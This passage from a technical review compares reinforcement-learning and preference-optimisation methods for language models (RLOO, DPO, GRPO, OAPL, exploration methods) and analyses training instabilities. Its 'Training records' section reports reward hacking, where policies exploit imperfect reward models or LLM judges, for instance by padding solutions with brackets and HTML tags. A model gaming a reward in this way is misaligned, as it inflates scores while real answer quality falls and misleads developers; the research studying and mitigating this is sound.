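In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most closely matched comparison on a preference task. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Both online methods sampled four new responses per prompt at every update and used the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM. The researchers also used this model to score the final results.

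The experiment compared RLOO with a method that used cross-entropy to fit the policy's implicit rewards to the reward model's scores, extended from pairs to groups of four. Sun and colleagues show that RLOO is equivalent to a squared loss on fresh samples, so both methods are regression losses, and RLOO is also a standard policy gradient.

The difference between them is easiest to see at the start of training, when the policy's implicit rewards are all zero. Suppose the four scaled rewards are 3, 1, 0 and 0. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three from each, which gives the responses weights of 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. The cross-entropy loss converts the rewards into target shares of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Subtracting the policy's predicted shares, which are 0.25 each, gives weights of 0.56, −0.14, −0.21 and −0.21. Cross-entropy thus limits the effect of extreme scores. If the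 first response's reward were 10 instead of 3, its RLOO weight would rise to 9.67, but its cross-entropy weight could not exceed 0.75.

The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out chatbot prompts, with win rates on AlpacaEval prompts in brackets. The offline runs used four responses per prompt from the starting model.

| Loss and reward model | Responses | 8B model | 70B model |
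|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Nemotron | Offline | 70.2 (72.3) | 77.1 (81.0) |
| Squared, Nemotron | Offline | 60.1 (63.8) | 76.1 (73.4) |
| Cross-entropy, Nemotron | New at every update | 78.6 (77.9) | 85.7 (85.5) |
| Squared (RLOO), Nemotron | New at every update | 77.9 (74.8) | 78.5 (76.1) |
| Cross-entropy, learned reward model | New at every update | 57.3 (58.5) | 52.9 (52.2) |
| Squared (RLOO), learned reward model | New at every update | 57.3 (56.7) | 52.6 (53.8) |

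For the 8B model, fresh responses reduced cross-entropy's lead on the chatbot prompts from ten points to less than one. For the 70B model, cross-entropy led by seven to nine points with fresh responses, but those figures come from one run per method. Sun and colleagues also report that RLOO broke down partway through training, while the cross-entropy version remained stable in all their runs.

The bottom two rows are closer to ordinary preference training, in which developers have comparisons but no access to the true judge. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it in place of Nemotron. Both losses then barely improved on the starting model, because the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while Nemotron's fell. Offline DPO, trained directly on the comparisons, won 70.5% with the 8B model and 81.7% with the 70B model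 on the same chatbot prompts. The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the choice between the two online losses. Sun and colleagues recommend online training when a strong reward model or checker is available, and rounds of offline training on new comparisons when there are enough human labellers.

Policy gradients look much better in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025), which trained models to reason before answering everyday requests. The DPO, PPO and GRPO runs used the same reward model, the same 7,560 prompts and eight responses per prompt, and each made about 120 updates. The figures below are averages over three chat benchmarks, one of which allows negative scores.

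| Starting model, after fine-tuning on example reasoning | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

GRPO scored 9 to 14 points higher than DPO. Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO "on-policy", but all its responses came from the model before DPO began, while PPO and GRPO kept sampling new ones. In the instruction runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO also scored lower than GRPO, but DPO mostly scored higher than GRPO when it sampled new responses at every update. Much of the gap in this table could therefore come from DPO's stale responses.

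Policy gradients can also differ more from each other than from DPO. When Bhaskar and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and trained the base Qwen model directly, GRPO scored 29.0, DPO 3.7 and PPO −19.4, hardly better than the untrained model. GRPO isn't necessarily the strongest policy gradient for preferences either, so a regression loss that beats it may not beat the best one available. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a variant called DPPO reached higher rewards than GRPO on two preference datasets with the same reward model.

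In *Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* (2025), REINFORCE outperformed online DPO, a regression loss, although both used fresh samples and DPO required two per query instead of one. The paper attributes this to DPO using only the ranking of two scripts and not their exact scores, an explanation consistent with the gap between DPO and REBEL in summarisation.

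The ranking can also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared online GRPO with offline methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, online GRPO solved 32.5% of problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for DPO, apparently because the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. Here too, the methods differed in collection schedule as well as loss. Of 20 DPO variants, none did significantly better than the original, and one did significantly worse.

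### OAPL on mathematics and programming

Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL, their squared-loss method, outperforms a policy gradient while training on much older samples than the policy gradient does. None of the experiments above shows this for a regression loss.

A mathematics experiment compared OAPL with GRPO for training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using the same training problems, batch size and eight responses per problem. OAPL refreshed the generating model every 50 updates. GRPO's samples were at most one update old, and importance weights corrected for differences between the generating and training software. Averaged over three runs, OAPL was more accurate than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks, AIME, HMMT and BRUMO, whether the model got one, five or ten attempts at each problem. OAPL training also remained stable when the generating model was refreshed only every 100 updates.

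GRPO's entropy collapsed during training, but OAPL's did not. This may explain why OAPL generally gained more from extra attempts, since varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. Ritter and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to OAPL's penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data and to the infrequent refreshes of that policy. They did not run OAPL with a refresh at every update or GRPO with a refresh every 50 updates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the schedule.

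Some of OAPL's advantage may also come from tuning. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of OAPL's two $\beta$ values and reported the best, but describe no similar search for GRPO. They did not tune the optimiser for either method. Their main chart uses the highest accuracy each run reached, so it does not show any later decline.

In programming, they tried to match DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO and several additional techniques. They started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder and used batched on-policy training with just two rounds. In the first round, they generated eight responses to every problem in DeepCoder's training set, removed problems with no correct response, and trained for one pass of about 400 updates without refreshing the generating model. In the second, they generated responses to 4,000 of the problems with the new policy and trained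 on them for four passes.

The model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, regardless of how many attempts the models had. OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses, and DeepCoder used about 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's responses had a lower length limit. Counting each of those as half a response reduces DeepCoder's total to about 580,000, which is still nearly three times OAPL's.

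This is good evidence that a policy can learn effectively from very old samples, but the saving is less certain. DeepCoder was an existing model, not a baseline trained for this experiment, and Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce its published score of 60.6%. They also evaluated four OAPL checkpoints on LiveCodeBench and reported the best, which slightly favours OAPL.

All the rewards came from checking answers or running programs. These checks are much less noisy than human preferences, and they don't become less reliable as the policy changes. With a learned reward model, OAPL would keep training on any mistaken scores until the next refresh. The experiments therefore show that OAPL can learn from old responses when the rewards are reliable, but they don't show that it would tolerate the reward errors that stopped improvement under both online losses in Sun and colleagues' tests.

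### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Task | New responses for the policy gradient | New responses for the regression loss | Matching of compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, safety, programming | Every batch | None for DPO; every round for iterative DPO | Not matched | PPO ahead, except that iterative DPO was as safe |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | General benchmarks | Every batch | None | Same preference data; DPO cheaper | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
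| Gao and colleagues | Summarisation | Every batch | Every batch | Similar set-up; REBEL faster than PPO | REBEL ahead by 3 points in smaller models, about level at 6.9B |
| Sun and colleagues | Chat | Every update | Every update | Same reward model, prompts and responses per prompt | Cross-entropy ahead of RLOO by 1–3 points at 8B and 7–9 at 70B; no clear difference with a learned reward model |
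| Bhaskar and colleagues | Chat with reasoning | Every batch | None after the start | Same number of responses; similar number of updates | GRPO ahead of DPO by 9–14 points |
| *Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* | Test scripts | Every update | Every update | Online DPO used twice as many samples | REINFORCE ahead |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | School mathematics | Online | None | Policy gradient cost 46 times as much at 0.5B | Policy gradient slightly behind the best offline methods at 0.5B, ahead at 1.5B |
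| Ritter and colleagues, mathematics | Competition problems | At most one update old | Every 50 updates | Same batch size and responses per problem; search reported only for OAPL | OAPL ahead |
| Ritter and colleagues, programming | LiveCodeBench | Every step | After about 400 updates | OAPL used about a third as many responses | OAPL level or slightly ahead |

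## Controlled experiments: performance per preference label

OAPL could have a reward for every response it generated because a program can check the answers. Human comparisons cost much more, so a developer may be willing to generate far more text to reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test of this tradeoff, and their results are the strongest evidence for updating a model after every small batch of labels.

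### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

All four algorithms start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Each uses one preference label per prompt on the same 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulates the human rater. It scores both responses to a prompt, converts the difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and uses that probability to sample the winner. For the final evaluation, the simulator estimates how often the trained model's answers would beat the starting model's on 1,000 other prompts.

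The algorithms differ in more than how often they refresh the policy that writes the responses.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Online with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the labelled responses | Starting model | Refreshed every 400 batches | Refreshed every batch | Refreshed every batch |
| Responses per labelled prompt | 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Pair sent for a label | The only pair | The only pair | Random | Most uncertain |
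| Unlabelled prompts used for the policy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive constant in the policy update | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### How the online algorithm uses a label

After each batch, the online algorithm uses the new labels only to train its reward model, which then predicts the probability $p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that response $y$ would beat response $y'$. The policy moves in the direction

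$$\Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\big)$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens before position $\ell$. The first part is a REINFORCE update with the predicted win probability as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline. The second part pulls the policy towards an anchor, $\pi_{\bar\theta}$, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the policy's own past weights. The anchor plays the part of a reference policy, but because it follows the policy, it limits the speed of change and does not hold the model near its starting point.

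The policy trains on four pairs of responses per label, compared with one in the offline algorithm. For a labelled prompt, it trains on the labelled pair and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen. It then trains on two pairs from a new, unlabelled prompt, one with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and one with the second-highest and second-lowest.

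The small constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, prevents a late decline in performance. Without it, performance rose and then fell sharply, as in earlier online algorithms. Stopping at an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the fall, but gave worse final results.

The paper does not explain why such a small change works. Suppose the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of beating $y'$. Since the algorithm uses each pair in both orders, the two responses get weights of +0.30 and −0.30. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the weights become +0.32 and −0.28, which adds a small push toward both responses relative to text the policy did not write. This push would cancel out on average if the responses were random draws from the policy, but it does not because the algorithm samples each token from the five likeliest and then picks responses by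 score. The constant may therefore work by keeping probability on text the policy produces, where the reward model has been getting labels. If so, it would not prevent collapse that has other causes.

### Picking the most uncertain pair

To choose a pair for labelling, the fourth algorithm, online learning with information-directed exploration, needs to know where its reward model might be wrong.

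Asghari and colleagues attach 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. One network in each pair keeps its random initial weights, and the other trains on the labels. Adding the outputs of one pair to the main estimate gives one member of an ensemble. The fixed random networks make the members disagree at first, and training removes the disagreement only on the kinds of responses that labels have covered. The pairs add well under 5% to the parameter count because all members share the same underlying language model.

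For each of the 120 possible pairs, every member predicts the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero. The outcome is equally unpredictable in both cases, but in the second the members agree that the responses are about equally good, so a label would add little.

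In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The same group had tried active selection two years earlier. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported that a reward model needed far fewer queries when an ensemble guided the choice of queries, but the language model stayed fixed throughout.

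### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

The exploring algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency. Asghari and colleagues put earlier gains from active exploration at two to five times.

The paper's figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

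$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

and extended both curves. At a million labels, the exploring algorithm's curve reaches a win rate that the offline curve reaches only at about a billion. The first number is five times the size of the largest run, but the second is 5,000 times. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million requires the exponent $b$ to be roughly twice as large for the exploring algorithm, and a modest error in either exponent would change the projection enormously. The formula also assumes that neither algorithm levels off before a win rate of 100%.

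### How much of the gain comes from frequent updates

The tenfold figure compares the best online algorithm with the worst schedule, so it combines the effects of fresh responses, more text per label, the nudge and exploration. The plain online algorithm, without the ensemble, is a better guide to the effect of timing. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the paper, the plots show that plain online and periodic training both beat offline training but do worse than the exploring version.

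The periodic algorithm is also a poor proxy for batched on-policy training. Each of its rounds takes 25,600 labels, so it had not yet refreshed its policy when the exploring algorithm matched the full offline run. The comparison at 20,000 labels therefore does not show how a schedule with rounds of, say, 2,000 labels would perform. Periodic training also starts afresh every round and uses a policy gradient. No arm of the experiment fits a policy in rounds with a regression loss and carries the weights forward, as DNO does.

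The online algorithm also generates eight times as many responses for each labelled prompt as the periodic one, and it trains on unlabelled prompts that the periodic one never uses. Some of its advantage could therefore remain even if it updated less often. An experiment could separate the effect of update frequency from these other differences by giving both algorithms sixteen responses per prompt, the nudge and the unlabelled prompts, and varying only the refresh interval.

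Simulation also suits the method because the simulated preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the reward model has the right form to learn them. The preferences are also stable and come from a single source, whereas a pool of people may disagree or produce cycles. The simulator returns labels immediately, which the algorithm depends on because it waits for 64 labels before every update. Asghari and colleagues did make the preferences hard to imitate by choosing a simulator much larger than the model being trained.

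Even with these reservations, this experiment gives the strongest reason to update often when labels are scarce. A model that improves after 64 labels can collect the next 64 on better responses, and the exploring version can avoid collecting more labels on something it has just learned. Long rounds delay both benefits until the round ends.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online from the labels alone, with no separate reward model, as online DPO does. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with the online algorithm. They don't specify which losses they tried, so the result is hard to compare with the successes of online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, where a reward model could judge every response and labels were not scarce. With one label per prompt, a learned reward model has an advantage because it can also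 score the fourteen responses that nobody labelled and the responses to other prompts. REBEL would have the same advantage, because it fits its policy to a reward model's scores. The failed attempts are therefore stronger evidence against learning from labels alone than against regression losses.

### Adding exploration to DPO

Regression methods can also choose their data better. The simplest way is to change the loss so that the policy writes less familiar responses.

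Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, showed why sampling from a frequently refreshed policy may not be enough. In their example, a single prompt has two responses, and the reference policy almost never generates the better one, so online DPO rarely samples it. With a KL penalty of $\beta$, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. For $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 comparisons. The same holds for DPO in large rounds and for offline DPO.

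Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. It then adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Minimising the new term makes responses typical of the reference policy less likely, which moves probability towards responses with little data. The next labels correct the policy if those responses are bad, and any good ones are finds that passive sampling would have missed. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible data distribution could cover the candidate policies, rather than on how well the reference policy covers them.

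The experiment used three large rounds, which the proof allows. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 27.2 on ArenaHard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9 for iterative DPO on the same schedule. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by three to four points, so a lead of about two points is weak evidence that XPO is better.

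The benefit also seems to fade in larger models. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on Reddit summaries, refreshing the policy after every update. XPO finished slightly ahead of ordinary online DPO at 1 billion parameters but fell behind at 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The paper also tested active preference learning (APL), from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). APL keeps the DPO loss and uses the policy's entropy and implicit rewards to select prompts and pairs. It saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion.

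A possible weakness of these bonuses is that they depend on what the current policy tends to write. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a few unlucky labels can make the policy drop a promising kind of response, after which it collects no data that could correct the mistake. Their method, DEPO, keeps a record of past comparisons instead. It describes each pair by a list of features $\psi$ taken from the model's internal activations and gives it a bonus proportional to

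$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over earlier comparisons. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and features have length 1. A pair that differs in a way no earlier pair did gets a value of 1, while a pair that differs in the same way as 99 earlier ones gets 0.1. DEPO adds this bonus to the DPO objective, and refreshes the policy that writes the second response only at fixed intervals. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other exploratory methods.

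### A regression loss with a reward model

Liu and colleagues' method, SEA, comes closest to combining Asghari and colleagues' approach with a regression loss. It too trains an ensemble of small reward networks on top of a frozen language model. For each prompt, the current policy generates a set of candidate responses. The first response is the candidate that a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest, and the second is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain across the ensemble. The policy then trains with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a mixture of the oracle's labels and pseudo-labels from the ensemble.

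SEA beat ordinary online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses. With DPO, it needed one-fifth to one-half as many labels as ordinary online DPO. Both methods updated equally often, so the saving came from better use of labels, not from update timing. At 1 billion parameters, adding active selection improved the results, and adding pseudo-labels improved them further.

If exploration helped as much in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, frequent updates and the other differences would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and models, and the gains may not multiply.

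An algorithm can select comparisons carefully without constantly updating its policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses one that updates infrequently and uses optimal design to select comparisons. This lets many raters work in parallel, and the algorithm still has guarantees on its performance and its number of queries.

### Uncertain pairs and clear pairs

Choosing which pairs to label is harder for DPO than for a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers to label. They used each rule to build a dataset of about 60,000 pairs, on which they separately trained a reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward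 model and averaged over four benchmarks for the policy.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be good (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

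Selecting pairs for their uncertainty produced a reward model about as good as random selection did, but clearly worse results with DPO. DPO learned most from pairs with a large difference in quality. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, a reduction of the same order as Asghari and colleagues'. The policy was not used to collect the data and was trained only once, after all the labels had been collected. Large reductions in labels are therefore possible without frequent policy updates, at least when stronger models can supply good answers to learn from. However, generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of computation, and Melikidze and colleagues claim to reduce only the number of labels.

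Results with the policy's own responses are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a version of APL in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. This version picks the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. APL gave no consistent advantage in win rate. With GPT-5 mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 66% with APL and 85% with random selection. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with APL, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. APL helped most with Gemma-2B, where it prevented the collapses that occurred in some runs with random selection.

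Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are informative enough to make selection unnecessary. But they tested only one selection rule, which used the policy's implicit rewards to measure the gap between responses. SEA, DRTS and information-directed exploration all use a separate ensemble, which can detect what the policy has not yet learned.

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm also uses the ensemble to avoid the conflict in Melikidze and colleagues' table. It collects labels for uncertain pairs, which improve the reward model, and then trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which need no labels. Ordinary DPO must use the same labelled pair for both purposes. SEA relaxes this constraint with pseudo-labels while keeping the regression loss, and nothing in its design prevents collecting the real labels in rounds.

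## Training records: how runs become unstable

Most scores in the experiments above come from a run's last or best checkpoint. Training curves cover the whole run, and they show two kinds of failure that developers call "unstable". Some runs fail visibly, as the reward drops, the gradients grow enormously and the model begins to write noise. In other runs, the training metrics keep improving while the answers get worse. Published failures of policy gradients include both kinds. Regression losses mostly fail in the second way, although Lanchantin and colleagues also saw online DPO diverge without warning.

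### Reward rises while the answers get worse

PPO's best-known failure occurs without any visible breakdown in training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for true human preference. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. The gold score also fell when they generated many samples and picked the one with the highest score from the imperfect model, a method that uses no policy gradient.

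A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a few responses. Suppose all responses deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates one of them by 3 points and scores the rest correctly. If the reference policy writes the overrated response once in a thousand attempts, the average error is only 0.003 points, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the KL-penalised optimum gives that response 29% of the probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, excessive length and an exaggerated style among the signs of this problem in the generated text.

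Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) recorded a severe case with GRPO in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and graded each solution with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

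| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| GRPO, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model ended far below where it started. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores climbed steeply while accuracy peaked early, and the solutions filled up with extra brackets and new HTML tags. When a program checked the answers instead, the larger model reached 72.9% without a penalty, so the judge, rather than the loss, caused the problem.

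Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The theory is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks in the reward. The size of the gradient also works as a warning sign, since it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. Ackermann and colleagues concede that a judge's errors could also be broad rather than narrow, and neither the penalty nor the warning sign would catch those.

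The problem persists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), a model held conversations with simulated patients and received the average score of up to four replies. It exploited the same repeated patterns, many beginning with "Okay", as a model trained on single replies.

### The sampler and the trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the program that generates responses and the one that computes updates can assign different probabilities to the same text. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed in August 2025 that this mismatch makes nominally on-policy training off-policy. A month later, the post *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked the mismatch to sudden collapse. In four GRPO runs, a 14-billion-parameter model learning to use tools improved for a while, then collapsed as its gradients exploded. The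 usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch of samples, so reusing old batches could not be the whole explanation.

Four failed runs cannot establish a cause, and a later version of the post limits its claims to the runs that support them. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the control those runs lacked. It describes a sampling program whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit and compares it with vLLM, a widely used fast one. The REINFORCE runs on a 30-billion-parameter model differed only in the sampling program. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after 280 updates, and its reward on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the matched run kept improving and reached 0.534.

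The mismatch starts with rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different sum. For most tokens the effect is negligible, but in these experiments the log-probabilities of a few differed by almost 1. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are affected more. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapse was often traced to a handful of tokens or even a single one. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the two differed by about 0.001 on the rest of the response.

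GRPO's clipped ratio does not solve this. Its denominator is the token's probability at sampling time, which developers can recompute in the trainer or take from the sampler. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tried both on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 updates, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 updates. With the sampler's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. In the matched run, it held at about 0.93.

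Recomputing the probabilities in the trainer hides the mismatch with the sampler, because the trainer then compares its probabilities only with its own. Estimates of KL divergence, which many developers watch for early signs of trouble, stayed nearly flat for 700 updates while the reward was already falling. Using the sampler's probabilities makes the mismatch visible, but the trainer still computes the gradient with its own arithmetic. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none in the matched set-up. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) concludes more generally that an update can improve the policy as the trainer computes it and still harm the policy that users get.

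Several remedies exist:

- *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, up to a cap.
- The *LongCat-Next* team filtered out the samples with extreme disagreements, after other approaches had delayed collapse by only a few updates.
- *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch grows during training and reduced it by repeatedly halving the learning rate.
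- *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports that Qi and colleagues eliminated the problem in 2025 by switching from one 16-bit number format, BF16, to the more precise FP16.

Exact matching removes the cause, but it makes sampling slower.

### Old samples and the limits of clipping

Clipping is also the usual protection against a policy that changes too much while it learns from one batch, but it cannot undo a large step because it only removes gradients. For a token with a positive advantage and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective is flat once the token's ratio passes 1.2. If one update raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the gradient of that token's term is zero, so the term does not push the ratio back to 1.2. Other tokens still have gradients, and because all tokens share the same weights, their updates can raise the ratio further. Only samples in which the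 same choice has a negative advantage push the ratio back down.

Clipping also does nothing on the first update of each batch, when every ratio is 1. The squared loss of Ritter and colleagues, by contrast, pushes the log-ratio back towards its target after an update overshoots. With $\beta = 1$, suppose the target for a response is a log-ratio of 0.38 and an oversized step makes the response three times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.10. The next gradient then lowers the response's probability, in proportion to the excess of 0.72.

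Clipping is still useful for stopping many small steps from adding up, though it handles a single large step poorly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that clipping contributes much more to GRPO than the importance weights do, because it limits how far the policy moves.

As samples age, it also matters more that a token's ratio ignores how likely the current policy was to write the text before it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact weight for token $t$ is the product of all the ratios up to that point, $\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_t$. This product has the enormous variance of any importance weight on long text, so their method, MinPRO, replaces it with

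$$\Big(\min_{i<t} \rho_i\Big)\,\rho_t$$

Suppose the current policy has become twenty times less likely to write the third token of a response, but its probabilities for the other tokens have barely changed. GRPO gives the later tokens their normal weight, even though the current policy would seldom reach them. MinPRO gives them a weight of about 0.05, however long the response is.

Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and delayed each batch of samples by a set time before training on it. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks. CISPO caps each token's weight but never discards its gradient, and M2PO is a version of clipping designed for old samples.

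| Age of samples, in updates | GRPO | CISPO | M2PO | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| 32–47 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| 64–79 | 47.0 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| 128–143 | – | – | – | 57.3 |
| 256–271 | – | – | – | 57.2 |

GRPO lost 11 points when its samples were 32 to 47 updates old, and its reward fluctuated sharply during training. MinPRO lost only about two points even at the longest delay. Its approximate weights also worked better than the exact weights, which use the full product and scored only 52.7 when samples were 64 to 79 updates old.

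The prefix correction explains only part of the improvement, however. M2PO lacks this correction and came within 0.7 points of MinPRO at 32 to 47 updates. All the runs also switched off the KL penalty, leaving the policy freer to drift, and trained on mathematics, where the rewards are reliable.

### The preferred response becomes less likely

The loss in a DPO run can fall while the policy becomes less likely to write the preferred responses, because the loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.31 if training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected response's by 5. It is also 0.31 if both log-probabilities have fallen, the preferred response's by 2 and the rejected response's by 12. In that case the preferred response is about seven times less likely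 than before, and the lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which the loss doesn't include.

DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists about a dozen papers that discuss it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it happens especially when the two responses are alike. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the mechanism as a spillover, in which an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others with a similar meaning. Lowering the probability of the rejected response can therefore lower that of the preferred response too.

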